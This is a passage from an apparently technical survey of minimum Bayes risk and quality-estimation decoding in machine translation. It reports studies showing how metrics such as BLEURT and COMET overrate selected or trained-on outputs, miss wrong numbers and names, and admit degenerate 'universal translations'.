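The metrics select translations with very different log-probabilities. One German sentence in the study describes an outbreak that came "mit Ansage", an idiom for something everyone could see coming. Beam search translated it literally, as "with announcement", in a sentence with a log-probability of −2.82. The two human translators did better with "predictably" and "on cue", but the model gave their sentences much lower log-probabilities, −18.1 and −18.74.

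This pattern is general. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that an English-French model gave human references much lower probabilities than it gave beam search outputs. The gap also appeared in per-token probabilities, so length alone does not explain it.

MBR decoding with BLEU, chrF or YiSi produced translations with log-probabilities between −11.2 and −13.2, close to those of beam search. The wording was also similar. Freitag and colleagues computed BLEU between each system's output and beam search's, and these three systems scored 70 to 77. With BLEURT v0.2 as the utility metric, the score was only 40 and the log-probability fell to −24.4.

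The earlier example, with "doctor" in 70 of 100 samples and "physician" in 30, shows why comparing embeddings does not remove the preference for common wording. Suppose the metric gives a match on the same word a similarity of 1 and a match between the synonyms a similarity of *s*. The advantage of "doctor" is then

$$(0.7+0.3s)-(0.3+0.7s)=0.4\,(1-s)$$

With an overlap metric that ignores synonyms, *s* is 0 and the advantage is 0.4. If embeddings raise *s* to 0.9, the advantage shrinks to 0.04, but "doctor" still scores higher whenever the candidates are otherwise equal. A metric that only measures similarity can weaken the preference for common wording but not reverse it.

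A metric trained on human ratings can reverse that outcome, because it may also learn what a good hypothesis looks like. For instance, if raters liked precise terms and the metric therefore adds more than 0.04 to the scores of hypotheses with "physician", "physician" wins. Nobody has shown that BLEURT works this way in detail, but its scores do not depend on a matching rule, so it can reward unusual wording.

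Overlap metrics had similarly favoured conventional wording in ordinary evaluation. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, point out that human translators often keep the source's word order and vocabulary, so BLEU rewards systems that do the same. They had linguists paraphrase the references as heavily as possible. With the paraphrases, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between BLEU and human judgements of 22 English-German systems rose from 0.72 to 0.79. In MBR decoding, overlap metrics similarly favour the wording the model repeats most.

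The preference for common words that Müller and Sennrich found is therefore a property of their overlap metrics, and a different utility metric can remove or even reverse it. Whether BLEURT actively favours improbable wording is less clear. A metric whose scores were unrelated to probability would select translations about as probable as a typical random sample, which is usually much less probable than beam search output. Freitag and colleagues do not report the average log-probability of their samples, so such a metric could explain the −24.4. Unlike Müller and Sennrich, they also did not count rare words, and longer translations also have lower log-probabilities.

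Selecting with BLEURT v0.2 moved the output away from the phrases that were most probable under the model, but no closer to the phrases the translators chose. The output scored about 25 BLEU points against the two human translations, while beam search scored about 34.

### Higher scores than a human translation

MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2 selected translations that scored 79.0 on that metric, against 75.6 for the human translation, but the translators found more than four times as much error in the machine output (1.661 against 0.388). BLEURT correctly scored the human translation above beam search output (75.6 to 71.6), and its ranking became wrong only after MBR decoding had selected for high BLEURT scores.

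One can estimate the over-fitting by measuring MBR decoding's gain as a share of the gap between beam search and the human translation. On BLEURT v0.2, the gap was 4.0 points and MBR decoding gained 7.4, or 185% of it. On MQM, the gap was 1.642 and MBR decoding closed 0.369, or 22%. The comparison is rough because a BLEURT point may not represent the same amount of quality everywhere on the scale, but no plausible rescaling would put this output above the human translation.

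Part of the excess is expected even without over-fitting to the metric. Two good human translations can differ a lot, so a translation close to many others tends to resemble a new reference more than one translator's individual version does. The high score is therefore weak evidence of how the output compares with a human translation.

Sampling noise does not explain the discrepancy. Freitag and colleagues checked how well the 1,000 pseudo-references stood in for a real reference by ranking all the candidates by their BLEURT score against a human translation. The MBR selection had a median rank of 8 out of 1,000, compared with 181 for the beam search output. When they instead selected the candidate that scored best against one human translation and ranked it against the other, its median rank was 18, so the pseudo-references predicted the BLEURT score better than a single human translation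 did.

These results suggest that the model was good enough and that BLEURT worked adequately with pseudo-references. Each of the five utility metrics also selected translations that scored higher on that metric, against a human reference, than beam search's translations did. For the selected hypotheses, BLEURT was valid enough to find better translations than beam search but not to measure how much better they were.

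Using the other version of BLEURT for evaluation would not have solved the problem. Translations selected with v0.1 scored 77.1 on v0.2, still above the human translation. The two versions share most of their training data and probably many of their faults. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the organisers of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, caution that automatic rankings may favour systems that use MBR or QE decoding, and they treat the human evaluation as decisive (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025).

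### When a higher BLEURT score means a worse translation

In the 2021 study, BLEURT scores and translators' ratings at least both favoured BLEURT's selections over beam search. Later experiments found that the scores and ratings could rank the selections in opposite orders. In *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023) drew 1,024 samples per sentence in six ways, always used BLEURT as the utility metric, and again had professional translators apply MQM. MBR decoding produced fewer errors than beam search in all four language directions and with all six kinds of samples, which considerably strengthens the case for BLEURT.

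Two of the six settings differed only in temperature. Both used epsilon sampling, which excludes every token whose probability is below a threshold, here 2%. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 2 makes them more even, so less likely wording appears more often.

| Direction | BLEURT, temperature 1 | BLEURT, temperature 2 | MQM error, temperature 1 | MQM error, temperature 2 | MQM error, beam search |
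|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | 78.6 | 79.6 | 1.04 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| English-Chinese | 67.2 | 68.9 | 3.61 | 4.40 | 4.77 |
| German-English | 76.1 | 76.4 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| Chinese-English | 70.2 | 70.1 | 3.02 | 3.38 | 3.61 |

In three of the four directions, the higher temperature raised both BLEURT and the error. For English-German and English-Chinese, the setting with the lowest BLEURT score of the six had the fewest errors, and the one with the highest score had the most. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes call this "reward over-fitting" and suspect that the high temperature lets the selection exploit weaknesses in BLEURT.

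The higher temperature lowered the log-probability of the English-German selections from −10.8 to −20.5. Some improbable wording is better than the model's first choice, as in the "mit Ansage" example, but much of it is wrong, and BLEURT scores do not reliably distinguish the two. One German source sentence concerned a security service monitoring a curfew. With nucleus sampling, which can keep very improbable tokens, MBR decoding selected a translation in which a guard "keeps watch over the premises". The model had given "premises" a probability below 2%, so epsilon sampling would have excluded it. In the examples the paper prints, every major error contained at least one token with a probability below 2%.

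Excluding improbable tokens before selection therefore protects against some of BLEURT's mistakes. The English-German human translation again shows the limits of BLEURT, because it scored 76.1, lower than all six MBR outputs, but had an error of only 0.55.

### A weaker translation model

A smaller translation model produced a much larger gap between BLEURT and the translators. Freitag and colleagues repeated the 2021 English-German experiment with a model of 93 million parameters. To save money, they replaced MQM with a scale from 0 to 6 that they had used alongside MQM in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. A 6 means perfect meaning and grammar, a 4 means most of the meaning survives with a few grammar mistakes, and a 2 means significant parts are missing. Three professional translators gave the ratings.

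With the larger model, MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2 raised the translators' average rating from 4.47 to 4.67. With the smaller model, it raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5 but lowered the average rating from 4.31 to 3.55, so a team that looked only at BLEURT would have adopted a change that made the translations much worse.

Freitag and colleagues attribute the damage to the samples, which were too poor to stand in for human translations. Poor samples must explain part of it, since BLEURT rose by only 0.8 points instead of 7.4, but they cannot explain all of it. The 70.5 was scored against a real human reference, so poor pseudo-references cannot have inflated it directly. BLEURT must also have overrated the selected translations or underrated the beam search output.

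They also mixed the two models. BLEURT was 79.0 when both candidates and pseudo-references came from the larger model, 76.2 when only the candidates did, and 73.0 when only the pseudo-references did. Weak candidates therefore lowered BLEURT more than weak pseudo-references did. The translators did not rate the mixed systems, which is unfortunate because the results with the smaller model had already shown that BLEURT could rank systems wrongly.

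Changing the size of the pool gave a similar result. With all 1,000 candidates kept, five pseudo-references were enough for a large BLEURT gain over beam search in English-German, reducing the metric runs per sentence from a million to 5,000. When Freitag and colleagues shrank the pool, keeping only the most probable samples gave lower BLEURT scores than keeping a random selection. They expected scores to rise further with more than 1,000 samples, but they had human ratings only for the full pool, so they could not say whether quality would rise too.

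### Selecting without pseudo-references

Freitag and colleagues also tried QE decoding on the same 1,000 English-German samples, using two reference-free versions of COMET that had been the best QE metrics in the two most recent WMT metric evaluations. On the scale from 0 to 6, the selected translations averaged 4.05 with the 2020 version and 3.44 with the 2021 version. Beam search averaged 4.47, and MBR decoding with BLEURT averaged 4.67. Some of the translations selected by QE decoding contained crucial errors or were unrelated to the source sentence.

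The QE metrics nevertheless scored their selections very highly. The 2020 version gave them 60.6, compared with 36.0 for beam search and 39.7 for the human translation.

Freitag and colleagues attribute the failure to QE decoding not comparing the samples with each other. In the four-candidate example, that comparison kept the bad translation D from winning. Without it, a bad translation can win with a single score that is too high, and a pool of 1,000 unfiltered samples offers many chances for such an error.

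The experiment does not isolate this effect, however, because the metric changed along with the method. BLEURT may have been the better metric for these samples. A cleaner test would compare MBR and QE decoding with two versions of one metric that differ only in whether they use a reference.

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) comes closer to that test by using COMET for MBR decoding and a reference-free version of COMET for QE decoding. Its candidates came from beam search or from nucleus sampling, which removes the least likely tokens, so fewer of them were bad. On all four datasets, QE decoding still raised COMET scores and lowered human ratings, although on one the rating fell only from 3.68 to 3.67 on a 1-to-5 scale. MBR decoding with COMET did better, with ratings significantly higher than those of beam search on the two datasets with small models and about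 the same on the two with large ones.

The same study also combined four QE metrics with the model's own log-probability, choosing the weights to maximise COMET on separate data. This method selected translations without pseudo-references, and so without relying on consensus among samples, yet human raters scored it about as high as MBR decoding with COMET, or higher, on all four datasets. When one QE metric overrated a bad translation, the other metrics or the model's low probability could offset the error.

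## COMET and wrong numbers and names

The BLEURT experiments relied on professional translators to show that the metric gave too high a score to translations selected with it. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used the selected translations to find which errors a metric fails to penalize. They ran MBR decoding with COMET and with overlap metrics and compared the mistakes in the output.

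In one of the study's German source sentences, a musician named Green left his band in 1970. With chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words, MBR decoding chose "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970." With COMET, it chose "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." The second translation is smoother English, but the year is wrong. In another sentence, the translation chosen with COMET misspelled the name of the Algerian president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene".

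MBR decoding can choose a translation with the wrong year even when nearly all the samples have the right one, because it chooses a whole sentence and does not vote on each fact separately. Suppose 90 of 100 samples have the correct year, 1970, and 10 have 1980, and the metric subtracts 0.03 whenever the years in a comparison differ. A candidate with 1980 then loses 0.027 on average and one with 1970 loses 0.003. The difference is only 0.024, so a candidate with 1980 wins if the rest of its wording scores 0.025 higher. A candidate with the same wording and the correct year would beat it, but the pool may not contain one.

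The same arithmetic applied to the "doctor" and "physician" example, but there it was correct to treat the two words as nearly equal. Treating 1970 and 1980 as nearly equal is a fault. Even if the metric does not systematically score wrong years higher, MBR decoding can select a translation with the wrong year when the penalty for that error is smaller than the score differences that come from wording.

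### Counting the errors

To check whether such examples were common, Amrhein and Sennrich trained one translation model for each direction between German and English, on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. They translated roughly 1,000 news sentences in each direction, using 100 samples per sentence as both candidates and pseudo-references. They tried two versions of COMET. The 2020 version was trained on Direct Assessment scores, where raters give each translation a single overall score, and the 2021 version was trained to predict MQM scores.

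A program compared the numbers in each output with those in the source, and the names of people with those in a human reference. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Output | Numbers, German-English | Numbers, English-German | Names, German-English | Names, English-German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.83 | 95.66 | 73.73 | 77.66 |
| Beam search | 95.91 | 95.73 | 71.55 | 70.03 |
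| MBR with chrF++ | 91.22 | 93.43 | 67.59 | 62.44 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.88 | 91.37 | 65.14 | 62.50 |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 90.34 | 89.14 | 65.33 | 54.17 |
| MBR with COMET (2021, MQM) | 82.35 | 77.10 | 58.15 | 53.31 |

Even the human translation scores below 100, because the program counts "15:00" for "3 pm" and "fifteen" for "15" as mismatches. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore manually checked the number mismatches in the MBR outputs. False alarms made up about 3% of all numbers, regardless of the metric used for selection. Genuine errors made up 4.4% with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the MQM version.

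The evidence on names is weaker. The name mismatches were not checked by hand, and some may be harmless spelling differences, such as "Mahmud" for "Mahmoud". For German-English, the 2020 version of COMET also did no worse on names than BLEU.

Beam search had the best number scores in both directions, ahead of all the MBR outputs. Part of the problem therefore lies in the samples, which contain more mistakes than beam search output. A metric that ignored numbers would select wrong ones about as often as they occur in the samples. Amrhein and Sennrich do not report that rate, so we cannot tell from their results whether the metric ignores wrong numbers or favours them.

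The MQM version surprisingly did worst, even though MQM is the more careful human evaluation. Another of their experiments suggests why. They used each metric to select the sample closest to two human translations, instead of comparing the samples with one another. The MQM version's number score rose from 82.35 to 91.35 for German-English and from 77.10 to 86.01 for English-German, while the 2020 version's scores barely changed. Much of the 16.6% therefore seems to come from the MQM version's difficulty with poor pseudo-references. With human references, both versions of COMET matched BLEU on German-English numbers but were still well behind it on English-German ones.

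### Changing one digit

The 2021 WMT metrics evaluation had already tested COMET by swapping a number in correct translations, and COMET mostly scored the correct version higher. But a pool of samples seldom contains both a perfect translation and a copy with one wrong number. Usually every candidate has some fault, so the selection depends on how heavily the metric penalises one fault compared with another.

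Amrhein and Sennrich measured those penalties with what they call an MBR-based sensitivity analysis, using the 2020 version of COMET:

1. Keep the 100 samples for a sentence fixed as pseudo-references.
2. Enter a human translation as a candidate and compute its average score against them.
3. Make one small change to that translation, such as a different digit in a year, and compute the average again.
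4. Record the difference, and average it over all the sentences.

The experiment added, deleted or substituted one digit in a number, or replaced the whole number. It made the same four kinds of change to names and randomly chosen nouns, using letters instead of digits. Averaged over both directions and all four kinds of change, the COMET score fell by 0.037 for numbers, 0.068 for names and 0.232 for nouns. Changing a noun therefore lowered the score about six times as much as changing a number.

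Part of that difference is reasonable, because changing a letter in a noun usually produces a misspelling, whereas changing a digit produces another well-formed number. But the gap remains when the whole word is replaced, which avoids misspellings. For German-English, a different noun lowered the COMET score by 0.320, a different name by 0.122 and a different number by 0.064.

Substituting a single digit, the error in the 1980 example, had the smallest penalty. It lowered the score by 0.024 for German-English and 0.011 for English-German. The absolute difference between the scores of two human translations of the same sentence averaged 0.111, so an ordinary difference in wording could easily outweigh a wrong year.

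The overlap metrics, BLEU and chrF++, behaved differently. Changes to numbers and names lowered the BLEU score by about 1.7 points, and changes to nouns lowered it by 1.05. With chrF++, changes to numbers lowered the score slightly less than changes to nouns (1.32 against 1.41 points), and changes to names lowered it considerably more (2.31). A noun often has several possible translations, so many pseudo-references already contain a different word, and changing the noun loses no match with them. A year usually has only one form, so changing it loses a match with nearly every pseudo-reference. Overlap metrics also give rare synonyms low scores because they match few pseudo-references.

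The samples were of mixed quality, which might have made COMET less sensitive than it would be in normal use. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore repeated the test with two human translations instead of the samples, and made their changes to beam search output. All three penalties grew, to 0.068 for numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns. Poor pseudo-references had evidently made COMET less sensitive, but the penalty for nouns was still more than five times the penalty for numbers. Most of the imbalance comes from the metric itself, so it also affects ordinary evaluation.

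### Retraining on synthetic errors

COMET may have seen too few wrong numbers in training to learn how serious they are. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich inserted errors into the numbers and names of German and English translations from COMET's training data. They gave each damaged copy the human score of the original minus a fixed penalty. They added about 61,000 such examples to the roughly 640,000 original ones and trained a new COMET for each of three penalties. The table shows how much a change then lowered the average score against the samples.

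| Changed item | Original COMET | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.219 | 0.393 |
| Name | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.198 | 0.343 |
| Noun | 0.232 | 0.219 | 0.279 | 0.337 |

The largest penalty eliminated the average gap between numbers and nouns, but substituting one digit still lowered the score less than substituting one letter in a noun (0.305 against 0.394 for German-English). The retrained metrics matched human rankings of translation systems about as well as the original did.

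The selected translations improved much less than these penalties suggest. The penalty for a substituted digit in German-English had grown more than twelvefold, but the F1 score for numbers rose only from 90.34 to 92.65. In English-German, the F1 score for numbers rose from 89.14 to 90.17. The scores for names rose to 66.48 in German-English and 60.48 in English-German. The retrained COMET beat chrF++ on numbers and BLEU on names in German-English, but in English-German it scored below both chrF++ and BLEU on numbers and names.

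One likely reason is that the sensitivity test used the same kinds of artificial edits as the retraining, which made the retrained metric look better than it was. Real samples can contain other kinds of number errors, in sentences that also have other faults. Some pools may also have contained no good translation with the right number.

The gap between nouns and the other two categories was narrowest when about 10% of the training data was synthetic, and widened again as the share grew. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that XLM-R, the underlying language model, learned very similar representations for different numbers and for rare names before COMET's training began. *The Inside Story* (2023) offers a related explanation. COMET encodes each sentence separately, so it cannot compare the numbers in two sentences during encoding, and different numbers may end up with similar encodings. Neither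 explanation has direct proof.

The retraining also made the metric less sensitive to untranslated text. Before retraining, replacing the human translation with a copy of the source lowered the score by 0.593 for German-English and 1.449 for English-German. After retraining with the largest penalty, it lowered the score by only 0.306 and 0.852, although the drop for a completely unrelated sentence hardly changed. MBR decoding is otherwise good at preventing copied text, so this kind of repair also needs testing on other errors.

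An alternative is to give COMET the information that overlap metrics use. In *BLEU Meets COMET*, Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) aligned each translation with the reference, marked each subword as matching or not, and gave COMET these marks as extra input. This raised COMET's accuracy on DEMETR, the collection of damaged translations, from 93.7% to 96.2%, while training on synthetic number and name errors left it unchanged. On ACES, a broader and harder collection, synthetic errors helped more than the marks did. In MBR decoding, the marks would come from pseudo-references, so they would flag a correct number as an error wherever a pseudo-reference had the wrong one.

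### Newer versions of COMET and MetricX

Unbabel, the company behind COMET, responded within the year with *COMET-22* (Rei, de Souza and colleagues, 2022), which combines a model trained on overall ratings with one trained on MQM that also labels each word as good or bad. Earlier versions had not detected wrong numbers and names reliably. In Unbabel's test, the metric passed if it scored a correct human translation above one with an inserted error. COMET-22 did so in more than 65% of cases for wrong numbers and more than 86% for wrong names. Guessing would give 50%, so the result for numbers is modest.

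The reference-free CometKiwi was more robust than COMET-22 in this test. Rei and colleagues infer that a metric given a reference relies on shared wording and can miss a small but critical change. Because MBR decoding supplies a pseudo-reference in every comparison, QE decoding may be safer in this respect, though it is more exposed to other errors in the metric's scores.

The difficulty of such a test depends on the correct translation that the faulty one is compared with. *ACES* (2022) builds on Amrhein and Sennrich's edits and arranges them in three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the two translations differ only in the number or name. At the hardest, the faulty translation is a copy of the reference with one wrong name, and the correct one is worded very differently. For example, when the reference lists Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna as influences on an album, the faulty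 translation is identical except that it has "Garza" in place of Madonna, while the correct one begins "The record was influenced by Madonna". A pool of samples can pose the same problem, because a candidate with the most typical wording may contain the wrong name.

*xCOMET* (2023) reports the most encouraging result. It describes a metric that both scores a translation and marks its errors. The training data included many deliberately damaged translations. When the researchers swapped numbers in translations into English from Chinese and Hebrew, the two sizes of xCOMET missed at most 3.2% of the changes. They missed between 3.7% and 9.8% of swapped names. In the Chinese-English data, either kind of error typically lowered the larger model's score by around 20 points out of 100. The paper concludes that the developers seem to have fixed the earlier weakness. However, the test resembles the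 easiest level of ACES, because it makes a single change to translations in which xCOMET had found no errors.

Evidence on MetricX is less direct. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) inserted single errors into translations of ancient texts, such as changing "duke" to "king". All the metrics missed some kinds of error, but MetricX-24 performed best overall. The study did not test wrong numbers, and Classical Chinese is very different from the metrics' training data.

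Organisers of a 2025 competition on translating names averaged the COMET score with a separate measure of how many names were correct. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) compares a translation model called NLLB with Gemini, prompted either with or without examples. All three had similar COMET scores, but Gemini translated the names better than NLLB with both kinds of prompt. A name is a small part of a sentence, so even if a metric detects wrong names, its average score over many sentences may not change much.

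None of these later tests repeated the original experiment, in which the metric chose from a pool of 100 flawed samples. Kovacs and colleagues found that neural metrics still overrate the translations selected with them, but that finding is about overall quality. A 20-point penalty should keep most wrong years out of xCOMET's selections, unless the candidates with the right year have faults that xCOMET penalises even more.

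## Training on a metric instead of selecting with it

In the experiments so far, the translation model stayed fixed and the metric was only used to choose among its outputs. A developer can instead train the model to score well on the metric, which removes the need to sample many translations of each sentence. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this with one metric at a time in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. Their English-German model trained on BLEURT ended up producing the same hotel review for many unrelated source sentences, and it scored higher on BLEURT than when it had translated properly.

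### Minimum risk training

Yan and colleagues began with ordinary translation models trained on human translations, 4.3 million sentence pairs in the case of English and German. They then continued with minimum risk training, which minimises the expected loss of the model's own outputs:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{\hat y\in Y(x)}P(\hat y\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat y,y)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *y* is the human translation of *x*, *ŷ* is a possible output, and the loss Δ falls as the metric's score rises. The inner sum should run over every possible translation, but Yan and colleagues approximated it with 12 candidates from beam search. Minimum risk training changes the model's probabilities, which MBR decoding leaves fixed.

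If one rescales the probabilities of the 12 candidates to sum to one, the gradient of the risk with respect to the logit (the unnormalised log-probability) of candidate *k* is *p*ₖ(Δₖ − Δ̄), where Δ̄ is the average loss. Each update therefore makes candidates with below-average loss more probable and the others less probable. The next candidates come from the updated model, so small shifts can accumulate.

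### The hotel review

Yan and colleagues trained models on six metrics in six language directions, each time keeping the version that scored highest on the metric used for training. The table shows how the scores of four of the English-German models changed. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

| Metric used in training | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
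| BERTScore | +0.7% | **+0.7%** | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | −14.8% | −3.0% | +1.7% | **+13.4%** |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | **+15.0%** | −435% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |

After the translation model was trained on BLEURT, its two most frequent outputs accounted for 689 and 386 of the 3,003 test sentences. They were the same hotel review, except that one had an extra capital letter. The review begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" ("Location of the hotel was basically excellent") and praises the staff with a non-word, "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "helphelpful". BLEURT gives this text 0.897 when the reference is the single letter "a", 0.869 when it is "123", and 0.834 when it is "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation because it scores well against any reference.

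These scores matter for MBR decoding too. Minimum risk training compares outputs with real human translations, so the failure comes from BLEURT itself overrating the text, not from poor pseudo-references.

The failure depended on the language. BLEURT rose by 29% and BLEU fell by 97% for English-Chinese, while for English-Finnish BLEURT rose by 2% and BLEU halved. None of the three directions into English collapsed, and COMET rose along with BLEURT. The German-English model reached its highest BLEURT score after 100 training steps, whereas the English-German model kept improving on BLEURT for 5,750 steps. BLEURT may be harder to exploit in English, but the study did not test why the results differed by language.

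BERTScore hardly changed, and training on it did no visible damage. BERTScore's matching rule probably helps, because no single sentence has tokens similar to those of every reference. However, the English-German model reached its highest BERTScore after only 100 steps, so this was a much shorter test. Yan and colleagues caution that metrics may share faults that this method cannot reveal.

Training on COMET did not cause a collapse either, but BLEU fell by 15%. The drop could reflect more varied wording, since selecting with BLEURT also lowered BLEU while translators found fewer errors. It could also reflect over-fitting. Yan and colleagues had no human ratings to show which explanation is right, although the hotel review is clearly a wrong translation even without ratings.

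### Two causes and two remedies

Yan and colleagues suggest two causes, one of which is skewed training data. The English-German corpus contains many hotel reviews that say nearly the same thing, such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so the translation model produces these sentences easily. The researchers suspect that BLEURT scores them leniently because its own training data comes partly from similar sources.

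The other is the way a metric computes its score. BARTScore relies on the probabilities of a text-generating model, which tend to be high for text that is easy to generate. The German-English model trained on BARTScore wrote "Mallorca!" over and over. Training on another version of BARTScore produced universal suffixes, which the model could add to a correct translation without lowering its score.

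Neither explanation is complete. The hotel reviews in the corpus explain the subject of the universal translation, but not why BLEURT scores it so highly against "a", and Yan and colleagues did not repeat the training without the reviews. A metric's design cannot fully explain the collapse either, because COMET, like BLEURT, is a network trained to predict ratings, and training on it caused none.

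The first remedy adds the ordinary training loss, which is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the human translation:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

A model that outputs a hotel review for every input gives human translations a very low probability, so the second term becomes large. With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable, and scores on the metrics trained on human ratings rose. Stopping the BLEURT training before the collapse raised BLEURT and COMET more but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

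The other remedy is to train on BLEURT combined with BERTScore or COMET, since one metric may penalise what the other overrates (developers can also combine metrics for selection). Yan and colleagues checked for repeated outputs by computing the entropy of the output frequencies. It was 6.58 bits after training on BLEURT alone and 11.55 bits with either combination. The maximum for 3,003 sentences is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55, so almost every output was different. The model was therefore no longer repeating the hotel review, but entropy does not measure whether the translations were good. COMET rose by about 14.5% when it was part of the combination, but it was no longer an off-target metric because the model was trained on it.

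### Why selection did not find it

Freitag and colleagues used BLEURT to select from 1,000 English-German samples, and translators found fewer errors in the selected translations than in beam search output. They used a different version of BLEURT, but the more basic reason they did not get hotel reviews is that selection can only return texts the model already generates. With *n* samples, the chance of returning a particular text is at most *n* times its probability. If the model would translate a news sentence as a hotel review one time in a million, MBR decoding with 1,000 samples would return the review for at most one sentence in a thousand, however highly BLEURT scores it.

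Training has no such limit. If each update multiplied the odds of the review by 1.5, 35 updates would raise its probability from one in a million to more than one half. The review was almost certainly not among the first 12 candidates for most sentences, so the model probably reached it in stages, through phrases that BLEURT slightly overrated. Yan and colleagues did not trace these stages.

Training also spreads an exploit from one sentence to others, because each update to the model affects all its outputs, whereas MBR decoding handles each source sentence separately. A text that scores well whatever the reference is reinforced by every training example in which it appears as a candidate.

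### Fine-tuning on MBR outputs

A middle course is to select translations with MBR decoding and then train a model to imitate them. Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, sampled 256 translations per sentence, selected one with BLEURT, and trained on it as if it were a human translation. The trained model could then use beam search, which takes far less compute than MBR decoding. The model that supplies the examples stays fixed during training, so an exploit the trained model learns cannot produce new examples that reinforce it, as it can in minimum risk training.

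An English-German model trained on its own selected translations of 200,000 web sentences gained 1.0 BLEURT points and 2.2 points on the 2020 version of COMET. A control model trained on its own beam search outputs for a smaller set of sentences got slightly worse, so the gain appears to come from the selection.

Finkelstein and colleagues also used a stronger model, Google's PaLM-2, to produce training examples for a smaller one. Their results let us compare over-fitting before and after training. Both smaller models in the table had already been trained on human translations.

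| English-German output | BLEURT | COMET (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2, greedy decoding | 78.81 | 63.23 |
| PaLM-2, MBR decoding with BLEURT | 82.43 | 63.76 |
| Smaller model trained on PaLM-2's greedy outputs | 77.60 | 61.61 |
| Smaller model trained on PaLM-2's MBR outputs | 79.39 | 63.62 |

Selecting with BLEURT raised PaLM-2's BLEURT score by 3.6 points but its COMET score by only 0.5. Training the smaller model on the selected translations instead of the greedy ones raised its BLEURT score by 1.8 and its COMET score by 2.0, so the gain was no longer concentrated in BLEURT. One possible reason is that an accidentally high score on one sentence gives the model nothing general to learn. The model could still learn a consistent preference of the metric, such as one for short translations.

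BLEURT and COMET were trained on the same human ratings, so the COMET gain may partly reflect a fault the two metrics share. Finkelstein and colleagues collected MQM ratings only for models trained on outputs selected with a QE metric. In those ratings, the error score fell from 1.183 for a model trained on human translations to 1.099 after further training on its own QE-selected outputs, and to 1.085 when PaLM-2's were used instead.

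Using the same metric in training and again in decoding caused over-fitting. For the original model, MBR decoding with BLEURT scored 1.6 COMET points higher than beam search. For a model fine-tuned on MBR outputs, the same decoding scored 2.8 points lower than beam search (55.21 against 58.02). QE decoding with MetricX on that model scored 60.03, so the harm came from using BLEURT twice and not from selection in general.

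Repeated rounds of training can have a similar effect. In *Chasing COMET*, Guttmann, Pokrywka and colleagues (2024) trained a Czech-Ukrainian model three times on its own outputs, selected with COMET from 50 candidates. On one test set, COMET rose in every round, from 0.8721 to 0.8896, but BLEURT rose from 0.7498 to 0.7641 over two rounds and then fell to 0.7578. They interpret this as over-fitting to COMET. The last COMET gain was not statistically significant, and BLEURT was still above its starting point, so three rounds did not produce anything like the hotel review.

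### Learning from the rejected translations

MBR decoding ranks the whole pool, and preference training also uses the translations that lost. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ranked samples with BLEURT and formed pairs of a winner *y*w and a loser *y*l. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then minimises −log σ(*M*), where σ is the logistic function and

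$$M=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the original model. The margin *M* grows when the winner becomes more probable or the loser less probable. With a small β, the probabilities must change more to produce the same margin, so the model moves further from the original.

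Yang and colleagues varied β for a Chinese-English model with 7.1 billion parameters. At β = 0.1, BLEURT rose from 60.3 to 64.5, but COMET fell from 77.0 to 71.3, BLEU fell from 16.4 to 9.9, and the outputs became repetitive. At β = 0.7, BLEURT reached 63.3, COMET rose to 77.7 and BLEU stayed at 16.4. Because only β differs between these two models, the results are good evidence that the damage depends on how far training moves the model. A developer who chose β by BLEURT alone would have picked one of the damaged models.

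They collected no human ratings, and justified relying on BLEURT by citing Freitag and colleagues' finding that translators preferred translations selected with BLEURT. But that finding concerned selection from a fixed model, and their own results at β = 0.1 show that a BLEURT gain from training can mean something quite different from a gain from selection.

The rejected translations may contribute to the problem. In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024), Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues compared training a model simply to imitate the preferred translations with contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a relative of DPO. They chose the pairs with a QE metric rather than MBR decoding. For translation out of English, imitation raised chrF from 49.49 to 50.28, while CPO lowered it to 47.69. The drop disappeared when they removed the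 human translations from the candidates, so whether CPO does harm depends partly on which translations it compares.

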